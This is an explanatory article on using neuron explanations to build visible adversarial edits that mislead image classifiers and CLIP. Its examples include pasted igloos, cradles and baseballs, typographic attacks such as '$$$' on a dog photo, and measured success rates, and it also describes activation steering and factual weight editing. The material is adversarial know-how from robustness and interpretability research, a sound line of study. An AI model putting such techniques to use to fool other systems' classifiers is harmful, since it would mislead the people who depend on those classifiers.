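# Changing a model's output by editing inputs to trigger neurons whose function is known

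## What does it mean to change a model's output through a neuron's trigger?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does its task well, but a person can learn almost nothing about how the program works by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of a trained network do. One way they do this is to describe what a single unit responds to, such as pictures of water or sentences containing "nobody".

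If an experimenter knows what content activates a unit and which answer the unit favours, adding that content to an input should move the network towards that answer. Researchers have tried this by pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale, and adding the word "nobody" to a sentence about people cooking.

### From neurons to probabilities

A neuron is one unit of a network. For a given input, the network computes a number for the neuron, called its activation, and people say the neuron fires when that number is high. Neurons are arranged in layers, the first of which works on the raw pixels or words, while each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled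 photographs from ImageNet. They found textures and simple patterns in the early layers, eyes, leaves and water in the middle, and abstractions close to the classes the network has to name near the end. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on every overlapping patch of the picture, and each neuron has a grid of activations, one per image position.

At the end the grid has to become an answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe an arrangement that many image classifiers share. The network pools each last-layer neuron's activations over all positions into one number. It then multiplies this number by a class weight, a learned number that every neuron has for every class and that may be negative. Adding up the products gives the class score:

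class score = sum over all last-layer neurons of (class weight × activation)

(There is usually also a constant for each class. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero, because it makes little or no difference to how well the network classifies.) Scores are not yet probabilities. A function named softmax converts them:

probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

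### The two facts that the method needs

An experimenter who wants to use a neuron has to know its trigger, that is, the content that makes it fire strongly. This knowledge comes from a neuron explanation, a description of the inputs on which the neuron fires. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote theirs as logical formulas, such as "water or river, and not blue". The experimenter also has to know which output the neuron pushes, and for a last-layer neuron the class weight gives this directly:

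change in class score = class weight × change in activation

Suppose a classifier has two classes, harbour and car park, and one of its last-layer neurons fires for the masts of sailing boats. The neuron's class weight is 1.5 for harbour and −0.5 for car park. For one photograph of a car park, the scores are 1.0 for harbour and 3.0 for car park. Since e^1.0 is about 2.72 and e^3.0 is about 20.09, softmax gives harbour a probability of 0.12 and car park 0.88.

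Someone then pastes a row of flagpoles into the picture. The neuron also fires for flagpoles, so its activation rises by 1.5. The harbour score gains 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and reaches 3.25, while the car park score loses 0.75 and drops to 2.25. The probability of harbour is now 0.73, and the classifier's output changes to "harbour" even though the picture has no water in it. If the activation had risen by half as much, the probability of harbour would have been only 0.38 and the output would have stayed "car park".

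The gap between the two class weights (2.0 in the example) decides the outcome, not the weight for harbour alone. A neuron with a weight of 1.5 for both classes would raise both scores equally and change nothing. A real example comes from Mu and Andreas, who studied a language model that classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. One of its neurons fires for "nobody" in the second sentence, and its class weights are 0.047 for contradiction, −0.053 for neither and −0.117 for entailment. The neuron therefore favours contradiction over entailment mostly by lowering the entailment score.

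These small weights can have a large effect because the activations in this model are large. Mu and Andreas show examples that strongly activate other neurons in the same model, with activations between 19 and 32. If the "nobody" neuron's activation rose by 20, the ratio of the contradiction probability to the entailment probability would grow by a factor of e^(0.164 × 20), or about 27.

Researchers can also use the formula to remove a neuron's trigger. In one image model, a neuron that contributes to the class "swimming hole" fires for water that is not blue. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto".

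### Where the formula stops being exact

The formula holds in the last layer because the model computes scores from that layer's activations using only multiplication and addition. It does not hold for neurons in earlier layers, because later layers combine their activations in non-linear ways, for instance by setting negative values to zero. The effect of one neuron then depends on the activations of others.

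In a middle layer of InceptionV1, for example, Carter and colleagues found a cluster of activations for windows that strongly supports the class "fireboat" and supports "streetcar" even more strongly. Which of the two classes the model chooses depends on the rest of the picture, such as water or buildings in the background. For layers like this one, they approximate an activation's effect on a class score by estimating how fast the score changes as the activation rises slightly, then multiplying that rate by the activation. This should work well for small changes, but pasting a baseball over part of a photograph is a large change, and the rate may not stay constant across it.

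Even in the last layer, the formula gives the whole change in the score only if every other neuron's activation stays the same, and I doubt that any visible edit to a photograph meets this condition.

The flagpoles in the example would activate neurons for vertical lines and for metal, and they would hide some of the cars. The true change in a score is the sum of class weight × change in activation over all the neurons, and the targeted neuron supplies one term of that sum. Carter and colleagues compared each of their patches with a patch of random noise to make sure that their patch did more than block out evidence for the original class. This comparison doesn't show whether a patch works through the intended neuron or through others that respond to the same object.

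### Editing the input, the activations or the weights

An input edit changes the picture or text that a model receives and leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers also intervene inside the model. They could use either approach, for example, to get a language model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

The input edit is to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in the prompt. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, a note by the AI company Anthropic on its 2024 demonstration, the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet contains a specific combination of neurons, which Anthropic calls a feature, that activates on a mention or a picture of the bridge. A sentence about the bridge therefore triggers this feature, and the model then computes its output as usual.

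Anthropic instead left users' prompts unchanged and turned up the feature directly while the model ran, which is activation steering. The altered model, which was available to the public for 24 hours, mentioned the bridge in reply to most queries. If a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic contrasted steering with a system prompt, which edits the input by adding text to it, and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training.

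Weight editing changes a model's learned numbers without retraining it. It could, for example, make the model place the bridge in Paris. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this kind of edit with Seattle's Space Needle in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method treats a matrix of weights in one middle layer as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers representing the subject retrieves another list representing what the model has stored about it. They computed the list for "Space Needle" from the activations that the name produces, searched for a second list that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix so that the first list retrieves the second, while changing the other entries as little as possible. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how an investigator can use the regular mathematical form of this change to identify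 the edited layer. An input edit can't be traced this way because it leaves the weights unchanged.

These interventions also test different things. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes steering experiments meant to check feature descriptions. But steering sets the activation by hand, so it tests only how the activation affects the output and would not reveal a wrong idea of the trigger. An input edit works as planned only if the experimenter is right about both what triggers the neuron and how the neuron affects the output. The weakness of this test is that the edit may also produce the expected output through neurons the experimenter never considered.

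### Visible edits as adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately builds to make a model give a wrong output. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses an equally broad definition, and notes that much of the literature restricts the term to small perturbations of inputs that the model handled correctly. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a modified sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour, with no limit on the size of the modification.

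A pasted igloo therefore counts as an adversarial example, although anyone can see it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) would class it as a replacement attack, which swaps out part of the input, rather than a perturbation attack, which shifts the input's values slightly. Mu and Andreas call their inputs "copy-paste" adversarial examples to distinguish them from the imperceptible changes that an optimisation procedure finds.

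A visible edit can change the correct answer as well as the model's output, so a changed output is not necessarily wrong. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, InceptionV1 answered "great white shark", which was clearly an error. When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball", which is hard to call a mistake because the picture then contained a huge baseball. Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which changed the correct label from entailment to neutral. The model answered "contradiction", which was still wrong, but establishing that requires judging the edited sentence afresh.

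### Which neurons make good targets

The flagpoles fooled the harbour classifier because its neuron responded to them as well as to masts, though flagpoles have no bearing on harbours. If the neuron had fired only for masts, an attacker could have raised its activation only by adding masts to the picture. Masts are decent evidence of a harbour, so "harbour" would then be a defensible answer, even for a car park. A neuron that fires only for good evidence gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

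A polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and judged 31% of them polysemantic. One neuron that contributes to the class "clean room" also detects ice and igloos, and adding an igloo to a corridor image changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". The baseball example has a similar explanation. Carter and colleagues found a detector that responds both to the red stitching on a ball and to the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark. In each case, the neuron contributes to the class because of one thing it detects, and the attacker activates it by adding the other to the image.

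A spurious cue is content that a model treats as evidence for an output although it is not. Here the neuron may have a single, perfectly clear meaning, and the fault lies in the connection between this meaning and the class. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, give the example of fingers for the class "band aid": fingers often appear in photographs of plasters but are no part of one. Carter and colleagues suspected something similar behind the noodles that they pasted into a picture of a frying pan to push the answer towards "wok", since the training pictures probably showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. (The noodles lowered the original classification less than their other patches did.)

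Singla and Feizi also measured how common such cues are. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the pictures that a network assigned to the class, multiplied each last-layer neuron's mean activation by its class weight, and kept the five neurons with the largest products. Five crowd workers then judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 neuron-class pairs were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the count to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000. Of these classes, 357 had at least one spurious neuron, and in 15 all five were spurious.

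These figures come from an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training tends to make neurons easier for people to interpret, so the share could well differ in an ordinary network. The figures also cover only the five strongest contributors per class, but those are the ones that matter to an attacker, and roughly one in eight is a sizeable number of targets.

None of this establishes that the method is reliable. The igloo and the baseball are examples that their discoverers chose to show. A fair test must measure how often an edit produces the predicted answer, not just any error, on inputs that nobody selected. It must also check whether the same edit works on a second model, and whether the approach carries over from image classifiers to language models. The hardest question is whether a successful edit worked because the description of the neuron was right, or whether the same patch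 would have worked anyway. Mu and Andreas warn against treating neuron explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

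## How is an explanation of a neuron turned into an edited picture?

Carter and colleagues got the idea for the baseball by looking through synthetic pictures of what InceptionV1 detects, where they noticed something like a baseball among the evidence for sharks. Mu and Andreas got the idea for the igloo by having a program write a logical formula for each neuron in one layer of a scene classifier, then reading the formulas for terms that didn't fit the class. In both cases a person chose the object and pasted it in by hand.

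### An atlas of activations

An activation atlas is a map of the activation patterns that occur in one layer of a network. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. Each record is a list of numbers, one per neuron in the layer, so it may have 512 entries. A program called UMAP then placed the million lists on a flat map so that similar lists lay close together. The researchers drew a grid over the map and averaged the lists inside each cell.

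A list of 512 average activations is hard for a person to interpret, so each list was converted into a picture by feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it produces roughly those activations. Each cell was also labelled with the class that its activations support most.

Each cell in the atlas represents a combination of neurons. Carter and colleagues preferred combinations because the network rarely uses a neuron alone, and they compare neurons to letters and common combinations to words. An edit based on the atlas therefore targets a pattern across the layer, so its success is weak evidence about any single neuron.

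To find content that might mislead the network, researchers compared classes that resemble each other. They took the activations that contribute strongly to either class and arranged them by which class they favour. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba end of the scale contained something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark end contained the detector for stitching and teeth, which supported "baseball" more than any other class. The researchers therefore chose a locomotive and a baseball as the objects to paste into pictures.

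The ball's pattern supports "baseball" more than "shark", but the network answers "shark", probably because a photograph of a whale already gives "shark" a high score. Suppose the scores are 8 for grey whale, 7 for shark and 0 for baseball, and each unit of ball area adds 1 to shark and 3 to baseball. A ball of two units makes the scores 8, 9 and 6, so the network answers "shark". A ball of five units makes them 8, 12 and 15, so it answers "baseball". The network's answer did change to "baseball" when the researchers enlarged the ball.

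They also measured how often such patches work by testing sets of ten, each including one of the published examples, on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of photographs. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph, the rate rose to about 50%.

These rates are decent evidence that the atlas can help people choose edits that work, because the researchers fixed the target class in advance and did not count other wrong answers. But the test was lenient, because the classes in each pair look alike, which makes it easier to switch the network's answer from one to the other, and the higher rate takes the best of several attempts per photograph. Carter and colleagues add that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch, that some pictures in the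 atlas have no effect when pasted, and that they tried only one network.

### Matching a neuron to a word

A person needs a good eye to spot a baseball in an atlas. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates this kind of search. It treats each neuron as a detector that marks where one kind of thing appears in a photograph, and checks which kind the neuron marks most accurately.

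This requires photographs in which people have already marked what is where. The researchers merged several such collections into one, called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

The program runs every photograph through the network and collects each neuron's grid of activations. The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges it to the same size by interpolating between grid points. It then makes a yes-or-no mask by marking the pixels where the activation is above a threshold, which is set for each neuron so that only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection exceed it.

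Each concept has a mask too, which consists of the pixels that people gave that label. The program compares the two masks by their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one of the masks

Network Dissection adds up the pixels over the whole collection before dividing. For each concept, it uses only photographs with labels of the same category, because some photographs lack material or texture labels, for example. The score is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they never overlap. The neuron gets the label of the highest-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues call it a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

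*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this is a low bar. Scores are low partly because the threshold limits a neuron's mask to about 0.5% of the pixels. If "water" covers 5% of them, the score can't exceed 0.1 even when every pixel the neuron marks is water. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron also fires for other things, or that it fires only for some of the water. The difference matters to an attacker because, in the second case, pasting in an arbitrary picture of water may do nothing.

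Bau and colleagues had people check the labels. Raters saw 15 pictures, each highlighting the regions that activated the neuron most strongly, and judged whether the label described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, they accepted 71% of the program's labels for neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but 37% of the program's, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

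Another of their experiments bears on whether single neurons are sensible targets. They replaced the 256 neurons of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contain the same information, and a network could classify just as well from them, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If meaning were spread evenly over all possible combinations, the mixtures would have matched as many concepts as the neurons did. So single neurons do seem to be special, although this doesn't contradict Carter and colleagues' view that the network uses them together.

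### From words to formulas

A one-word label leaves out the other things a neuron responds to, which an attacker needs to know. In an example from Mu and Andreas, Network Dissection labels a neuron "bullring", with a score of 0.05. Their own program, which can combine words, produced a formula for the same neuron that includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts and excludes football fields. The score rose to 0.17 with ten terms. The neuron detects sports grounds in general.

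"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" kept the threshold and score of Network Dissection but allowed concepts to be joined by "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a small collection of images has 10,000 pixels, of which the threshold puts 50 in a neuron's mask. The table shows the search for an explanation of a neuron that fires for water unless the water is blue. The pixel counts are invented.

| Explanation | Pixels it covers | Pixels shared with the neuron's mask | IoU |
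|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 25 | 25 ÷ 225 = 0.11 |
| water or river | 260 | 40 | 40 ÷ 270 = 0.15 |
| (water or river) and not blue | 130 | 36 | 36 ÷ 144 = 0.25 |

Adding "or river" makes the explanation cover more pixels, but it picks up 15 of the neuron's active pixels that "water" missed. Adding "and not blue" removes 4 of the neuron's active pixels and 126 inactive ones, so the score rises again. The real neuron with this formula scores 0.13.

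Trying every formula is impossible. The photographs have 1,105 different concepts, which gives more than a billion ordered choices of three concepts before anyone has decided how to join them. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, a shortcut that extends only the most promising candidates. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Score every single concept and keep the best ones, which form the beam. Mu and Andreas keep ten.
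2. Join each formula in the beam with each single concept, and score the results.
3. Put the new formulas together with the old ones and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the formula with the highest score.

If the search can add a concept to a formula with "or", "and" or "and not", it scores about 33,000 formulas per round, which a computer can manage. But it can miss a good formula whose parts score badly on their own.

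Mu and Andreas applied the search to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, which has 512 neurons. They used a version trained on Places365, a large set of photographs sorted by type of scene. With one concept per neuron, the mean score was 0.059. With up to ten it was 0.099, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas brought little more. (They also ran the search on a language model that judges pairs of sentences.)

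Neurons are also easier to tell apart by formula than by single word. With single words, 15 neurons shared the label "pool table" and only 42% of the labels belonged to one neuron alone, while 97% of the three-term formulas were unique. Some of this improvement would occur anyway because there are far more formulas than words, but an attacker targeting a particular neuron needs a description that fits it better than it fits neighbouring neurons.

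A mean of 0.099 is still low. For a typical neuron, about nine tenths of the pixels in either mask are in only one of them. Mu and Andreas suggest that some of the mismatch comes from noisy activations, neuron errors, and concepts that Broden doesn't label. A formula with such a score is a reasonable hint about what to paste, but the attacker still has to test it.

### Choosing what to paste

To build an edit, Mu and Andreas choose a class and rank the neurons by their class weight for it. A neuron with a large weight may contribute little on normal photographs if it rarely fires, but an attacker can still use it by supplying the trigger. Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of the top neurons, many of which make sense. For example, the neurons with the largest weights for "fire escape" include one for houses, porches and townhouses.

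Another neuron has the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape". According to this formula, a cradle should activate the neuron even though it is unrelated to fire escapes, so Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street. ResNet-18's prediction changed from "street" to "fire escape".

The cradle neuron's formula looks incoherent, but the neuron detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged 31% of them polysemantic. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as words for bathrooms. Another 28, such as the cradle neuron, detected something coherent that the words in their formulas didn't name. The remaining ten detected a special case of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

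So at least two of their published edits exploit neurons that they count as meaningful. The cradle works because, like the flagpoles in the harbour example, it supplies a visual pattern that real evidence for the class also contains. The attacker used the formula to find the right object, but the reason it gave was slightly wrong. Someone who took the formula literally might have tried a bus, which would work only if it showed the right kind of vertical bars.

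For the class "clean room", the neuron used in the igloo edit has the formula "martial arts gym or ice or fountain". For "viaduct", a neuron has the formula "washer or laundromat or viaduct", and pasting laundry machines onto a picture of a forest path changed the network's answer from "forest path" to "viaduct". The network may respond to a row of round doors as it does to a row of arches, but that is a guess.

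The swimming-hole edit removes a trigger instead of adding one, so it should lower the score for "swimming hole". The formula and the class weight are enough to predict this drop, but not to predict that "grotto" will replace "swimming hole" as the output, since that depends on which class had the next highest score and on how the blue affects the other neurons.

It is hard to tell from these cases how common good targets are. Mu and Andreas found that the network tends to be more accurate on inputs that activate neurons with high scores (the correlation is 0.31). Neurons with low scores are therefore more likely to be active when the network makes mistakes, which should make them attractive to an attacker, but their formulas are the least reliable guide to what will activate them.

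### The same pictures in other networks

Mu and Andreas gave the edited pictures to three other networks trained on the same photographs: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. All four networks agreed on the original pictures. After the edits, their outputs were as follows:

| Edit | ResNet-18 (the network with the known neurons) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole, water made blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
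| Corridor with an igloo | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| Street with a cradle | fire escape | street | neither of the two | fire escape |
| Forest path with laundry machines | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |

Five of the twelve attempts on other networks produced the same answer as ResNet-18. The blue water and laundry machine edits each worked the same way on two of the three networks, the cradle edit on one, and the igloo edit on none. Mu and Andreas conclude that when an error carries over, the networks share a bias in their training photographs, and that the igloo edit exploits a peculiarity of ResNet-18.

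The conclusion is plausible, because the networks have different designs and the photographs are the main thing they have in common. But the researchers didn't look in AlexNet or ResNet-50 for a neuron that responds to something other than blue water. Blue water changes the colour of a large part of the picture, so quite different neurons could have changed these networks' output from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

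Some of the failures aren't really errors either. "Igloo" is a fair answer for a picture containing an igloo, as is "laundromat" for a picture of laundry machines in a forest. Like the enlarged baseball, these pasted objects activated detectors for themselves more than they activated the misleading connection.

### Size, position and the missing success rate

A reviewer asked how much the results depend on the pasted object's position and size, so Mu and Andreas added an appendix that varies both for the igloo, the cradle and the laundry machines. When the object was too small, the network kept its original answer. When the object was large enough, the igloo produced "clean room" quite reliably, while the cradle was less reliable. With the laundry machines, the network sometimes answered "aqueduct", a near miss for the target "viaduct".

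Small objects may fail because such networks average a neuron's activation over all positions when computing class scores. Suppose that a neuron has a grid of 7 × 7 positions. If the object raises the activation by 10 at four positions, the average rises by 40 ÷ 49, or about 0.8. If it raises the activation by the same amount at sixteen positions, the average rises by about 3.3. A larger object also hides more of the original scene, which removes evidence for the original answer. This effect does not depend on the neuron, and Mu and Andreas have no control for it like the patches of random noise that Carter and colleagues used.

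The appendix shows that the igloo edit works at more than one spot, but it tests only a single corridor. Mu and Andreas chose their cases by hand, and they don't report how many neurons or objects they tried, how many edits failed, or how often an igloo would change the answer across many corridors. One conference reviewer complained of "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements". That seems right to me. The cases prove that such edits exist, but they give no basis for estimating the chance that the next one will work. Later researchers automated the pasting to count successes.

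### Descriptions in ordinary language

The formulas can contain only concepts that someone has labelled, so the program had to describe vertical rails as cradles and buses. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) built MILAN, which describes neurons in free text instead. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and the regions of those images where it fires. The researchers collected such sets for about 20,000 neurons, showed each set to three people, asked them what the regions had in common, and trained a captioning model on the answers.

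The most probable caption is often a vague one, because "objects" fits nearly everything. MILAN corrects for this by subtracting a penalty for phrases that people would use for many neurons:

score of a description = log(probability given the neuron's regions) − 0.2 × log(probability for any neuron)

Suppose the captioning model gives "objects" a probability of 0.10 for a particular neuron, and people use that description for 5% of all neurons. "Animals and vehicles" has a probability of 0.05 for this neuron and 0.0005 across all neurons. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −1.70 and "animals and vehicles" scores −1.48, so the more specific description is selected even though it is half as probable for this neuron.

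On networks MILAN had not learned from, its descriptions were closer to people's than the alternatives were. On a measure of similarity in meaning between texts, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas at most 0.03. I wouldn't read too much into the formulas' low score. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the formulas draw on a smaller vocabulary and are often complicated, and a measure designed for ordinary sentences probably gives a low score to a string of "or" and "not" even when the formula is right. Agreement between people describing the same neurons in these classifiers was also only 0.17 to 0.27.

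To find neurons worth attacking, the researchers used numerical representations of word meaning to look for descriptions that contain very different words. This automates part of what Mu and Andreas did by reading formulas. The researchers first deleted such neurons from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and found that its accuracy fell much less than when they deleted random neurons. These neurons seem to contribute relatively little to accuracy while still being exploitable by an attacker.

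For their pasted-image attack, Hernandez and colleagues chose a neuron that MILAN described as detecting animals and vehicles. It connects directly to the class scores and strongly influences "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They took three ImageNet photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted in the central object from other photographs that contained them. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the image as "amphibian". They present this as an example of a vehicle triggering an animal class, but give no success rate.

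This example is problematic because the full name of the ImageNet class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle". Frogs and salamanders have separate classes, such as "tree frog" and "axolotl". "Amphibian" is close to the right answer for a pasted military vehicle, so the network may have recognised what was in the picture. A pasted vehicle supports the researchers' claim only when the network's answer is a real animal, such as the hermit crab, which the same neuron also makes more likely.

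## Why can a written word mislead a vision model, and can this be repaired?

The "amphibian" example depended on the wording of a class name. In the classifiers described so far, that wording matters only to the people who judge the answers, because the network only has numbered classes. In CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021, the wording is part of the classifier. CLIP also responds to words inside the picture, so an attacker can trigger a neuron with a handwritten word instead of a pasted image of an igloo.

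### How CLIP turns a label into class weights

CLIP has two networks, one that converts a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training on captioned pictures from the internet adjusts both networks until a picture's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a label for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose list is most similar to the photograph's.

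Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the comparison with this formula:

score of a label = (x · Wt) ÷ (length of x × length of t)

Here x is the list of last-layer activations for the picture, t is the list for the label, and W is a learned table of numbers that converts t into a list with one number per neuron. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Wt therefore does the job of the class weights in an ordinary classifier, except that the user gets new ones by typing a new label. (The formula is approximate because CLIP gives some image positions more weight than others when it pools the activations.)

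Because CLIP's scores are divided by the length of x, activating one neuron can lower a label's score even if the label gives that neuron no weight, which couldn't happen in the harbour classifier. Suppose that CLIP has only two neurons, one for dogs and one for money. The label "dog" gives them weights of 2 and 0, and the label "piggy bank" gives them 0 and 2 (with the label's own length already divided out). A photograph of a dog produces activations of 3 and 0, so "dog" scores 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and "piggy bank" scores 0. Someone then writes dollar signs on the photograph, which raises the money neuron's activation to 4 and the length of x to 5. "Piggy bank" now scores 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, while "dog" drops to 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, even though the dog neuron's activation is still 3.

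### Neurons for a thing, its drawing and its name

Goh and colleagues found many neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in several forms, and they call these multimodal neurons. One fires for photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, for comics and drawings of the character, for spiders, and for pictures of the written word "spider". For comparison, they show a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

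Training on captions is a plausible explanation. The word "spider" can appear in the caption of a photograph, a cartoon or a book cover, and the picture network has to give all three a list of numbers that matches the word's. Goh and colleagues argue that text networks tend to develop neurons for topics, and that the picture network must have similar neurons to match them. Recognising letters probably helps too, since the caption of a shop sign photograph often includes the shop's name. Goh and colleagues also examined a version of the model trained to produce text word by word instead of matching pictures with captions. Its neurons looked much the same, which suggests that the captions matter more than the matching procedure.

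The researchers mainly used two tools to identify what a neuron responds to. One was feature visualisation, the method that produced the pictures in the activation atlas. The other was collecting dataset examples, the existing pictures that activate the neuron most. They also rendered English words as pictures, fed them to the network and noted which words activated each neuron. This last check is especially useful to an attacker because it tests how neurons respond to written words, which are what the attacker plans to add.

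Dataset examples can mislead about what a neuron responds to if they include only its strongest activations. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures that activate one neuron to different degrees. The word that activates it most is "Ghana", and its strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar symbols. Its medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity.

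In a sample of 50 last-layer neurons, the researchers judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% unclear. Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to things whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which suggests that the network can recognise letters.

CLIP can also represent something without a neuron for it. OpenAI reports that the model often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information lies in a combination of activations.

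### From the finance neuron to a success rate

Neuron 1330 in RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model, fires for piggy banks and for the text "$$$". When Goh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote dollar signs over a picture of a dog, the model classified it as a piggy bank. They call this a typographic attack. It also works with handwriting on real objects, and their best-known example is an apple with a paper note that reads "iPod".

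Piggy banks and dollar signs both have to do with money, so one word describes the finance neuron well, and it isn't polysemantic in the way the igloo neuron is. The classifier goes wrong by treating evidence of a topic as evidence of an object. "$$$" is a spurious cue for "piggy bank", much as fingers are for "band aid".

To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers wrote a text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if the text changed the model's answer to the intended class. They used a linear probe, a set of class weights learned from labelled ImageNet photographs and applied to CLIP's activations. The probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the attack.

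| Intended class | Text | Source of the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | class name | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | $$$ | neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The igloo and the cradle lack this kind of measurement. This test is also stricter than the one for the activation atlas patches, which only had to switch the answer between similar classes, because a Siamese cat has nothing in common with most of the 1,000 photographs. Text that merely hid part of the picture would cause errors, but those errors would rarely all be "waste container".

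The researchers did select the texts, however. They found some by looking for neurons that respond to particular words, and others by trying all the short ImageNet class names, which produced "shark", "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod". Anyone can write the name of the desired class on a picture without knowing anything about neurons. Knowledge of neurons is useful for finding texts like "meow" and "$$$", which don't name the class. The success rates for the four texts of this kind range from about one in three, for the piggy bank, to nearly all.

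### Is the list of labels to blame?

CLIP has to choose from the labels it receives. If the list contains "apple" and "iPod" but not "an apple with a note that says iPod", no label fully describes the picture, and "iPod" at least matches the note. On this view, the mistake lies in the list rather than in the model, and a user could avoid it by adding labels that mention the note.

The linear probe weakens this objection because it uses no written labels. Its class weights come from ordinary photographs of waste containers, and the written word "trash" still activates the neurons that support that class. But the probe is also limited to a fixed list of classes, so it can't output "a dog with writing on it" either.

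Defense-Prefix, a defence by Azuma and Matsui (2023), gives a better idea of how much the labels matter. It inserts a learned token, which works like an invented word, into every label and leaves the picture network unchanged. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested it on ViT-L, a larger CLIP model, using photographs of objects with handwritten notes on them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 62% on a set of 1,000 photographs, and from 51% to 83% on a set of 180.

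The objection is partly right, since better labels can prevent many errors, but the model still got 38% of the photographs in the larger set wrong. To name the note in the labels, a user would also have to know in advance what an attacker would write.

### How vulnerable newer models are

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive measurements. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For each photograph, the researchers made a copy with the writing painted over and another with the same word in a computer font.

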